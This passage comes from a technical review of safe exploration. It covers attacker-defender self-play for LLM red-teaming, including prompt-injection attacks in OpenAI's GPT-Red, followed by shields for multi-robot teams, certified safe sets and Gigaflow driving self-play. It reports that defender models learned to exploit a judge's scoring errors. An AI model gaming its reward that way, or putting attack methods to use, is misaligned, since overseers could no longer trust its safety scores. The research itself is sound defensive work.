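| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 86.6% → 53.9% | 88% → 62% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.4% → 48.9% | 88% → 80% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74.2% → 37.2% | 76% → 66% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5% → 21.4% | – | 98.4% → 93.6% |
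| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | – | 99.2% → 80.6% |

Jaques gives the headline results as up to 95% fewer harmful outputs and only 5% more refusals. The 95% matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests in one benchmark, where its rate of harmful outputs fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Averaged over nine safety measures, the four models that already had safety training improved by 33% to 45%. The 5% matches the drop in Llama's answers to harmless prompts written to look suspicious, where the share it failed to answer rose fourfold, from 1.6% to 6.4%. On a different set of harmless requests, Llama answered slightly more after training.

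Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Diversity, measured by differences in meaning, was 17.8% higher with self-play.

Later tests confirmed the safety gains but found larger losses in helpfulness. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with Self-RedTeam's public code, the share of disguised requests that succeeded fell from 58.6% to 11.5%. But the model then answered only 72.8% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests, and its score for general helpfulness fell by more than half. Differences in set-up may explain the larger losses, since Liu and colleagues saw compliance drop to 52.8% when they trained Llama without private reasoning. AdvGame's own Llama defender did no better, answering 69.9% of the same harmless requests.

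Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained separate attackers and defenders with another algorithm, GRPO, and found that a stronger attacker produced a safer defender. Disguised requests succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 31.7% of the time after training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 21.2% of the time after training with one twice that size. But the defender also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, 88.8% instead of 95.6%.

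They report that, with attackers of the same size, their defenders answered 95.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, while AdvGame's answered 81.2%. But they took AdvGame's figure from Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge. The original model scored 95.6% under one judge and 82.4% under the other, so almost all of the difference comes from the change of judge.

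### Why the defender would be safe at equilibrium

Self-play has a theoretical attraction too. Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own policy, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof rests on these premises:

1. One player's gain is the other's loss.
2. The judge gives −1 to every harmful answer and at least 0 to every safe one.
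3. The defender can refuse any prompt, and a refusal counts as safe.
4. The attacker can send any prompt.

Suppose that the players are at equilibrium but the defender would answer some prompt $x$ harmfully. The attacker could then send $x$ every time and hold the defender's score to −1. Since the attacker is already doing as well as it can, the defender's equilibrium score must be −1 as well. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything. It could therefore do better by changing its policy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. With $V$ as the defender's average score and stars marking the equilibrium policies,

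$$V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*) \;\le\; V(x,\pi_D^*) = -1 \;<\; 0 \;\le\; V(\pi_A^*,\text{refuse}).$$

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. For a random defender, the proof limits only the average score on each prompt. Suppose the defender's equilibrium score is 0, and on a certain prompt it gives a harmful answer worth −1 10% of the time and a safe answer worth 0.5 the rest of the time. Its average on that prompt is 0.35, which is above 0, so the attacker gains nothing by sending the prompt and the harmful answers can persist.

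A stricter kind of equilibrium closes this gap. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) derives safety guarantees for a game with separate attacker and defender models. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes that game's equilibrium as subgame perfect, which means the defender gives its best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The defender therefore never gives a harmful answer when a refusal would score higher.

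The rewards used in training fit the premises only loosely. With the equal weights in the table of scores, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge considers harmless scores 0, the same as a refusal, so the argument works only if the harm weight is larger than the refusal weight. Liu and colleagues also interpret the smaller rewards as limits on which policies the players may use. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, but one of these limits rules this out by forbidding the defender to refuse harmless requests. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts and answers the rest safely could take its place, but the proof must then assume that the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

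### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Liu and colleagues say that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will find one. Disguised requests still succeeded against their trained models in 21% to 54% of cases, so either training had not reached an equilibrium or another of the theorem's premises did not hold.

One obstacle is that the defender can forget how to resist old attacks while it adapts to new ones. Yu and colleagues measure this by replaying old successful attacks and checking whether they now succeed more often than before. Their method, DACE, stores these attacks and mixes them into later training. For an attack with $s$ recorded successes and $f$ failures, the estimated threat is

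$$\hat p = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

One success gives an estimate of 0.67, and a refusal after that lowers it to 0.5. DACE discards an attack only if the estimate is below 0.45 and the counts add up to more than 2, so one lucky refusal is not enough. The counts shrink a little each round because old results become less informative as the defender changes. DACE also picks attacks partly at random, based on how uncertain their estimates are, so little-tested ones get another trial.

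Training can also be unstable. Paulus and colleagues generated their training examples with a slowly moving average of each model's recent versions. Without the averaging, disguised requests succeeded in 49.5% of cases instead of 8.5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an untrained attacker lets the defender dominate, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. When they trained the attacker alone first, the average success rate of disguised requests fell from 32.1% to 21.8%, although results without this step varied widely over the three runs.

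### Whether the judge is right

The guarantee covers only answers that the judge classifies as harmful. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the defender can still produce answers that cause it at equilibrium.

The judge used by Paulus and colleagues normally compares two answers and picks the better one. When they had it score each answer separately instead, the success rate of disguised requests rose from 8.5% to 30.8%, even though the rewards recorded during training looked better. They take this as a sign that the models had learned to exploit errors in the scores.

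AdvGame also drops the zero-sum premise. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer and teaches the defender little about safety. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This game is not zero-sum, so the proof by Liu and colleagues does not apply to it.

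Liu and colleagues checked for errors of this kind by testing with judges not used in training, and the safety gains remained. This is good evidence that the defender had not merely learned the quirks of one judge. The equilibrium argument, however, requires a judge that is right about every prompt the attacker could send. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge alongside the two players, using labels chosen by a majority vote of several experts. This could help the judge stay accurate on new attacks, but its accuracy still depends on the quality of those labels.

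### Whether the attacker can write every real attack

In the proof, the attacker can send any prompt. In practice, the attacker is a language model with constraints that real users don't have. It starts from a limited set of seed requests, and a penalty keeps its writing close to that of the original model.

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues deliberately trained the defender against readable text only. Two automated methods that write readable attacks succeeded against the Qwen2.5 defender in 7.2% and 10.0% of cases, while one that produces unreadable text succeeded in 25.3%. The unreadable text succeeded about as often (23.4%) against Self-RedTeam's defender, which was much weaker against the readable attacks.

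Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, and its gains were smaller against attacks spread over several turns. These attacks succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model on 40 of the 50 requests, down from 44, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

Even an attacker that could write every real attack may settle on a few that work. In GRPO, the attacker makes several attempts at the same request, and each attempt's learning signal depends on how its reward compares with the group's average:

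$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a signal of +2.65, whether it repeats an earlier attack or reveals a new weakness. Each failure gets −0.38, even if it was an original attempt that nearly succeeded. Repeating what works is therefore the safer choice for the attacker.

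In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) followed this process over 24 rounds of attacker training. Attacks that resembled a success from the previous round succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled a failure, so each update moved the attacker further towards attacks like its earlier successes. After 12 rounds, an attacker facing a fixed defender kept 50% of its original diversity, while one facing a learning defender kept 89%. Learning defenders delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. Tava ran each condition only once, but *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three earlier runs with learning defenders, in which attackers kept 60% to 64% of their diversity after 24 rounds.

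These results qualify the claim that self-play alone keeps attacks varied. The studies differ in algorithm, reward and measure of diversity, and Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

Novelty bonuses attack the problem directly. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) trains the attacker to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Bigr].$$

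$R(y)$ is the reward for the defender's answer $y$, and the KL term keeps the attacker $\pi$ close to its original version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The next term rewards randomness in how the attacker writes a prompt $x$ from its instructions $z$. Each $B_i$ is a bonus for a prompt that is new in some respect, such as its wording or meaning, and the weights $\lambda$ set the strength of these incentives. *DiveR-CT* (2024) instead treats attack success as a constraint, which leaves the attacker freer to seek novelty than maximising success would.

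In one experiment in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a bonus for differing from a set of reference attacks slightly lowered success on familiar tasks and raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, however, training collapsed for no apparent reason.

An attacker can also earn a bonus for new wording by rephrasing an old attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two methods for keeping word choice varied did little to make strategies more varied. DACE therefore defines novelty over a grid of 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack. The bonus is highest for the least-used of the 120 combinations, and successful attacks earn twice the bonus of failed ones. Yu and colleagues report broader coverage of strategies and better resistance to unfamiliar attacks. However, the attacker gets no credit for discovering a kind of attack that the designers left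 out of the grid, and a list of important features in the warehouse has the same limitation.

### Self-play with many defenders

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker against a population of defenders to keep its attacks varied. Training the attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. The attacker mainly practised prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page. Each defender earned reward for ignoring those instructions and finishing its original task.

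In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced many defenders that resisted different attacks, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those that faced attackers whose abilities stayed fixed.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a test modelled on a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts, but this was partly a test against an attacker GPT-5.6 had already seen in training. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition, but people had written those against earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. On types of task and strong attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged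 from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content.

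## Learning safety without visiting unsafe states

Attacks on a chat model, staged crashes and restarts near the junction all let a learner fail in training so that it fails less often afterwards. The argument for this assumes that a learner needs data about a hazard to avoid it reliably, that those data come from encounters with the hazard, and that encounters in a simulator harm nobody. Several methods drop at least one of these assumptions. If these methods work well enough, there is less reason to lead agents into danger.

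### Blocking unsafe joint actions

A shield is a separate program that rules out dangerous actions, so an agent can stay safe without any data about the hazard. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two designs. Pre-shielding limits the agent's choice to safe actions, while post-shielding lets the agent choose freely and blocks any unsafe choice. Both designs usually require a model of what actions do and an exact rule for what counts as unsafe.

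*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields in small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to reach a goal without an adversary catching it. The shield accounts for the worst move the adversary could make, and the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught. Encountering a hazard does not guarantee that an agent learns to avoid it. In a world with lava, for example, an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training.

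With several agents, the shield has to judge joint actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) compared one central shield for all agents with several shields that each cover some of them. Both kept the agents safe during learning, but the separate shields handled larger teams better. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024), the computation needed for a shield grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Each extra robot adds more of these variables.

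A central shield also has to communicate with every robot at every step. If each robot has its own shield instead, A's shield must allow or block A's move without information about B's. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example much like the warehouse junction, in which two agents are safe unless both choose the same risky action. To guarantee safety whatever the other agent does, each agent's shield has to block that action, even though one agent could take it safely if the other didn't.

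Their remedy is a contract, in which each agent takes on an obligation that the others' shields can rely on. At the junction, B's obligation could be never to advance while A is at the edge. With both robots at the edge and nobody behind them, the shields leave these moves:

| Shields | Moves open to A | Moves open to B | Joint actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central shield | Depend on B's move | Depend on A's move | 8 of 9 |
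| Separate shields, no contract | Wait, back up | Wait, back up | 4 of 9 |
| Separate shields, B gives way | Advance, wait, back up | Wait, back up | 6 of 9 |

Before training, a program checks all the obligations in a contract together. It starts with every state that breaks no obligation. It then discards any state from which the robots, choosing their moves separately, cannot guarantee that they will stay within the remaining states, and repeats this until there are no more states to discard. If the starting state remains, the robots can follow the contract without ever breaking the safety rule.

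Training uses one accepted contract at a time. The program periodically picks the next one based on the team's recent reward under each contract, plus a bonus for contracts it has tried less. This is directed exploration among contracts that are all safe. The best contract may not be the one that permits the most moves, because a stricter one can settle who goes first so that the robots don't have to learn it.

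Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments. In three of them, including a robotic warehouse, no set of separate shields could enforce the chosen safety rule without a contract. Where such shields existed, contracts raised the team's reward towards that of a centrally controlled team with a shield.

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate and has a finite number of states, and if each robot can work out its permitted moves from its own observations. B can do so at the junction because it detects A once both are at the edge. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also builds shields for agents that see only part of the state. The combinations that reached the most targets had no collisions.

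### When no robot may move

Suppose C again follows A with a small gap, and a fourth robot, D, follows B in the same way. A's shield blocks it from advancing because B might advance, and from backing up because C might move into the gap. B is stuck between A and D for the same reasons. A and B can only wait until C or D happens to back up.

A contract in which B gives way would clear this jam if A used its right to advance. However, Adalat and colleagues write obligations in a logic that can express "never" but not "eventually", so a team that waits forever would also pass the safety check. The robots have to learn from the reward that they should move.

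Some designers of robot controllers therefore make freedom from deadlock a separate requirement. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) detects when two robots are approaching an intersection symmetrically and adjusts their speeds early so one goes first. In its intersection tests, every run succeeded without a collision. In simulations, *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) has robots yield according to preferences the designer assigns. Such methods help when the designer already knows where robots will get in each other's way.

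### Learning a shield from collisions

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a model and a safety rule. Their agents learn a shield while they learn their task, and the only safety information they receive is a signal when a violation occurs. A network gives each agent $i$ a score $F_i(s,a_i)$ between 0 and 1 for each of its actions, and the shield permits actions that score above 0.5. The network combines these scores into a prediction of whether the joint action is safe:

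$$F(s,\mathbf{a}) = \max\Bigl(D(s,\mathbf{a}),\; \min_i F_i(s,a_i)\Bigr).$$

If A and B both advance and collide, training pushes $F$ for that joint action towards 0.01. Since $F$ cannot be lower than the smaller of the two individual scores, at least one robot's score for advancing must also fall, and that robot can no longer advance. The other still can, which breaks the symmetry that left both robots waiting. The term $D$ lets the network score B's advance as safe when A waits, even if B's shield forbids it. The method also divides each robot's scores by the highest of them, so at least one move always scores 1 and every robot has a move available.

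Melcer and colleagues tested this on a navigation task and two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, with ten runs each. In every task, the number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero for shielded agents. Unshielded agents in the kitchens kept colliding late into training, and agents with a large penalty for collisions learned nothing useful. Shielded agents received nearly as much reward as unshielded ones.

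This result supports the premise that safety data come from encounters with unsafe states, because the agents had to collide before the shield could learn what to forbid. The method also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that every state offers at least one safe joint action. Two robots that reach the junction at top speed have no safe joint action left. Melcer and colleagues suggest also treating any action that leads to such a state as unsafe, but leave this to future work.

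### Expanding a certified safe set

An agent can also learn where danger lies from measurements taken at a safe distance. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a rover on Mars that must avoid steep ground. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, starts from a few places that it knows to be safe. It assumes that a safety value $g(s)$, such as one based on slope, changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A place is safe if its value is at least $h$. Exploration repeats these steps:

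1. The agent takes noisy measurements and calculates a range for the true safety value at each place nearby.
2. It looks for new places $s$ close enough to a certified place $s'$ that $l(s') - L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert \ge h$, where $l(s')$ is the lower end of the range at $s'$.
3. It certifies those that it can reach from its current safe set and return from by a safe route.
4. It travels through certified places to the most uncertain one from which the set might still grow.

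Suppose the threshold is 0, the value at one spot is at least 0.3 and $L$ is 0.1 per metre. Every spot within 3 metres of it then passes the second step. If the value can actually change by up to 0.2 per metre, a spot 3 metres away could have a value of −0.3, and the rover might drive to an unsafe spot that it had certified as safe.

When the assumptions hold, the agent stays safe throughout with a probability the designer chooses, set to 95% in the experiments. Exploration ends after a finite number of steps, and the agent then looks for reward inside the certified set. The method is directed exploration because it seeks uncertainty, but it never requires the agent to visit an unsafe state.

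On a map of real Martian terrain where a sixth of the cells were too steep, CoLSAFE-MDP had no safety violations, while an older method had one. CoLSAFE-MDP also explored in 0.79 seconds instead of 10.73 and earned a higher average reward. Murali and colleagues report that it certified 1,979 states as safe, against 674 for the older method. The map has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct cells, and the size of this advantage is unclear.

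At the junction, the safety value could be the distance between A and B. Distance changes gradually, so a central controller could in principle rule out collisions without causing any. A record of collisions alone would not work, because it switches from safe to unsafe in a single step. However, the robots do not detect each other until both are at the edge, so they cannot measure the distance in time. CoLSAFE-MDP also requires knowing where each action leads, so if A used it alone, A would need to know B's next move.

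*Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) extended this kind of method to agents that do not know one another's policies. Each agent learns from measurements which places are safe for it alone, and predicts the other agents' moves from their past behaviour. It then prefers actions with a low estimated risk of a jointly unsafe combination. The designers have to list those combinations in advance, so the robots would need to know beforehand that meeting in the junction is dangerous. The agents also observe everyone's positions and actions.

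### Learning only from safe data

A learner could also copy the range of behaviour that has proved safe and improve only within it. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, start from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$ that stays among safe states. It can come from a hand-written controller or from recorded data. It need not be good at the task, but it has to vary enough to try different safe actions. The learner estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ of each action and then follows the policy

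$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

Here $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a little probability added to every action, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the learner favours familiar behaviour.

Suppose A always waited at the edge in the recorded data, so that $\tilde\pi_b$ gives waiting a probability of 0.998 and the other two moves 0.001 each. The network was never trained on an advance there and wrongly rates it 2 points higher than the other moves. A then advances 0.7% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, but 96% of the time with $\lambda = 0.2$. The pull towards safe behaviour can fail if estimates for untried actions are too high.

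Lim and colleagues acknowledge that without unsafe examples, the value estimates contain no explicit signal that separates risky actions from safe ones. On FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes, their method still learned better policies than the ones it started from. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, it generally tilted the pole less than other methods at the same score. But in two of six CartPole settings, it estimated the behaviour policy poorly, became overly cautious and scored badly.

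Both tasks have a single agent, and safe data are harder to define when safety depends on other agents. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 meetings in which A advanced ended in a collision. Leaving out the collisions gives a dataset of 900 meetings in which advancing always worked, so a learner would estimate the risk as zero. The data have to come from a policy that is safe whatever B does, not just from runs that ended well.

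### Judging accidents that never happen

People can recognise many dangers without watching them happen. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) describe a DeepMind method, ReQueST, that shows people imagined behaviour and asks them to rate it. It starts with a model of how the environment responds to actions, trained on random behaviour or safe demonstrations. A program uses the model to generate four kinds of behaviour:

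- behaviour whose reward is most uncertain, measured by how much several reward models disagree
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal mistakes that an agent would exploit
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which is likely to include accidents
- behaviour unlike anything generated so far.

A person gives each step a reward, and a network learns to predict these rewards. An agent acts in the environment only after this training, using the predicted rewards to plan ahead.

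ReQueST can gather data about unsafe states without the agent encountering them. It still uses directed exploration, but it searches for uncertainty, novelty and danger inside a model. In one test, the agent trained at one corner of a map and later started at the opposite corner, close to a trap. With enough ratings, its crash rate fell to zero, while agents trained with other methods crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of runs. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game. Simulated users supplied the ratings in both cases, so neither test measured how well people spot danger.

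At the junction, the program could generate a scene in which A and B both advance, and anyone watching would rate it badly. The program would first need a model that predicts how both robots move. If B brakes later than the model predicts, people would approve scenes that end in collisions with the real robots. Leike and Reddy note that such models can be hard to obtain, and they leave tests with other agents to future work.

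### Arriving in danger without practice

Advocates of training in dangerous states reply that a policy kept away from them may be unable to recover if it reaches one later. Suppose one robot meets a dangerous situation on one trip in 10,000 and collides in half of them. Another meets one ten times as often but has learned to escape 99% of the time. Over 100,000 trips, the first robot has five collisions on average and the second has one.

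A shield makes recovery unnecessary as long as its assumptions hold. Under the contract in which B gives way, A can safely advance whenever B is at the edge. If the warehouse adds a robot from another maker that ignores the contract, A will advance into that robot's path without having practised stopping. The robots that Gadipudi and colleagues trained behind a filter had a similar weakness when they acted without it.

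In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first trained a safety policy to return a system to a stable condition, such as a pole standing nearly upright on a cart. They used a simulator that could start episodes anywhere, including close to failure. They then kept this policy fixed while they trained a second one to reach chosen positions.

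While the second policy explores, the program estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to restore stability in the worst 10% of cases. On the cart, the safety policy takes over if the estimate exceeds 70 steps or the system comes too close to a limit. The second policy regains control once the estimate for its own proposed action falls below 30 steps.

The protected learner made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps with the cart and at most seven in a million steps with a simulated drone. Some runs had none. With the cart, it reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an unprotected learner, partly because some goals were close to the limits. Having the safety policy take over at 30 steps eliminated mistakes with the cart but made many more goals unreachable.

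All the cart's mistakes in the main version happened while the safety policy was in control. Typically, the policy's value estimates disagreed sharply just before a failure, which suggests that it had trained very little on such states. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run. These failures support the reply about recovery, since the safety policy protected the cart least where it lacked practice. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest using directed exploration for safety, by rewarding the safety policy during pretraining for entering states where its estimates disagree.

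### When the simulator is wrong

Visiting unsafe states in a simulator is harmless, but the behaviour learned there may be unsafe on a real robot. Suppose robot A learns in simulation that it can stop within 1 metre, and that braking 1.1 metres before the junction gives the fastest safe delivery. If the real floor has 20% less friction, A needs 1.25 metres to stop and overruns by 15 centimetres. Training for speed makes this worse, because it rewards A for using up any safety margin that exists only in the simulator.

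The simulator can also model B's behaviour incorrectly. For example, A may have learned to escape by backing up because the simulated C always stopped when A stopped. If the real C reacts one step later, backing up causes a collision. An agent that had never practised this escape might have waited instead.

No amount of simulated practice can reveal an error that every simulation shares. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the general point that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some prior assumption about the system. Their own assumption is a known limit on how far reality can differ from an initial model, which can come from a simulator. They draw many possible versions of the dynamics, $f^1,\dots,f^M$, from within that uncertainty and look for a policy that keeps the cost below the threshold in all of them:

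$$J_C(\pi, f^m) \le d \quad \text{for } m = 1,\dots,M.$$

In practice, they tighten the limit a little to allow for gaps between the samples. For A, the versions might include stopping distances from 1 to 1.3 metres, so A would brake early at first. Real measurements would then narrow the range and let it brake later. The proof can require a very large number of samples, although far fewer gave safe policies in experiments, including some on real robots.

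Wendl and colleagues instead keep a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, as a fallback. Their algorithm, SOOPER, adds up the cost so far in an episode and estimates how much more could follow if the agent took its next action and then switched to the fallback. The estimate includes an extra charge where the model is uncertain. The agent may take the action only if

$$C_{<t} + \gamma^t\, \hat Q_C(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

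where $C_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $\hat Q_C$ is the cautious estimate of future cost. With a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.4, an action with a discounted estimate of 0.5 is acceptable, but one with 0.7 triggers the fallback.

Between real episodes, the agent practises in a model learned from the data collected so far, where it can try unsafe behaviour. A practice run ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would get from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever another safe behaviour would bring more reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations directs exploration towards data that would improve the model.

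In five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, SOOPER stayed within its safety limits throughout learning. It also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around three tyres to a goal. Over five runs, the car met the safety constraint throughout and finished with about twice the reward of its fallback policy. This is direct evidence that practice in simulation can make real exploration safer, at least for one vehicle among fixed obstacles. The proof requires a fallback policy that stays within the limit under every version of the dynamics the designer considers possible.

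That requirement is harder to meet in a team, because B's policy is part of the dynamics that A faces. If B is still learning and starts to drive twice as fast, A's fallback may not allow for its behaviour. Separate fallbacks can also conflict. If A and C detect danger at once, A may back up while C moves forward to clear the corridor behind it, and they may collide in the gap. Trainers would have to practise the fallbacks together, with different speeds and gaps, to find such conflicts before the robots rely on the fallbacks.

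## Undirected self-play at scale, and what a fair comparison needs

Trainers who want robots to practise together at different speeds and gaps can set up those situations by hand or train an adversary to find them. They can also simulate so much ordinary traffic that the situations occur by chance. If simulation takes little enough compute, self-play, in which the other agents are copies or versions of the learner, may produce rare dangers without anyone searching for them. It also exposes robots to dangers that arise as they become more competent, because A and B learn together to hurry.

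### 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple tested this idea with a driving simulator called Gigaflow (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). It runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors (GPUs), and each world has between 1 and 150 road users. Agents drive from random starting points to random destinations on one of eight maps, which the program stretches, shears and flips. The researchers scripted no scenarios and used no human driving data.

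A single policy controls every agent, but the agents differ in size (from a pedestrian's to a large vehicle's), in how they respond to throttle and steering, and in their reward weights for things such as collisions, comfort and staying in lane. The policy receives the weights of the agent it is controlling but not those of the agent's neighbours, so it has to handle cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic.

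A full training run covers a trillion agent steps, equal to 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving. It takes under ten days and about 1,900 GPU-hours. At the reported price of less than $5 per million km, the run costs under $8,000.

The table compares the resulting policy with the best earlier method in each test. CARLA is a simulator with hand-designed traffic events, while nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded traffic. The policy had not trained on scenarios from any of these benchmarks, although its training maps were variants of CARLA's.

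| Test (score out of 100) | Gigaflow | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, val14 scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised their own Waymax score, based on progress, collisions and driving off the road. Their policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes. They reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. Most of the others involved benchmark cars that swerved into it or scenes that began mid-collision.

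Difficult skills appeared late in training. In one diagnostic scene, an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one. After a billion steps, agents avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, all got through without incident. A harder scene, in which three flows of traffic merge without lights, took a trillion steps to master. These results support the case for scale, since nobody had built either scene into training.

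The best-known result is an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. But they measured their own figure in an easier setting than training. All 50 cars in each world ran the same policy with safety-minded reward weights, and the policy treated its own car as 10 cm larger on every side. They also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements and had the policy make decisions more than four times as often. The result shows that copies of a careful policy can share a road for a very long time between incidents, but it is weak evidence of how often one of them would crash among human drivers.

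### How undirected Gigaflow is

Gigaflow does not choose where to explore by looking for danger, but it does choose what to learn from. Most driving is uneventful and teaches the network very little. The training algorithm therefore estimates each step's advantage $\hat A_t$, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected, and discards the step if

$$|\hat A_t| < 0.01\,\hat A_{\max},$$

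where $\hat A_{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest advantage. If that is 10, any step with an advantage between −0.1 and 0.1 goes. The rule discards about 80% of all steps and makes training 2.3 times as fast.

In a smaller experiment of 660 GPU-hours, training without the filter levelled off at a clearly lower score on one CARLA test, and agents failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time. Filtering therefore seems to improve final performance as well as save time.

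This filtering is partly directed, because it uses what the learner has already learned to select informative experience. Like prioritised replay, it cannot select a danger that the simulator never produced. If all dangerous steps pass the filter, their share of the training data rises fivefold, whereas an adversary can make such steps thousands of times more frequent.

Gigaflow also makes traffic more dangerous than careful drivers would. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. A fifth of episodes have no working traffic lights. The designers fixed these rates in advance instead of adjusting them to what is difficult for the learner, so these hazards do not count as directed exploration. The designers did, however, draw on their knowledge of what goes wrong on roads.

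Without such disturbances, self-play would run short of dangerous examples as the agents learned to drive safely. At the incident rate in the safety test, 1.6 billion km of driving would contain only about 530 incidents. Gigaflow is therefore good evidence that training can work without an adversary, but weaker evidence that plain self-play is enough.

### What later systems added

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) argue that randomisation alone gives too little exposure to rare situations. Their simulator adds construction zones, crashed cars, parked vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians to real maps. During training, it samples stretches of driving more often when their advantages are large, instead of applying a cut-off. The policy scored 94.19 on val14, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. On InterPlan, a set of 80 scenes with unusual hazards, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66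 for the best earlier planner. Gigaflow has no published InterPlan score, so these results cannot show how much the constructed hazards add to large-scale self-play.

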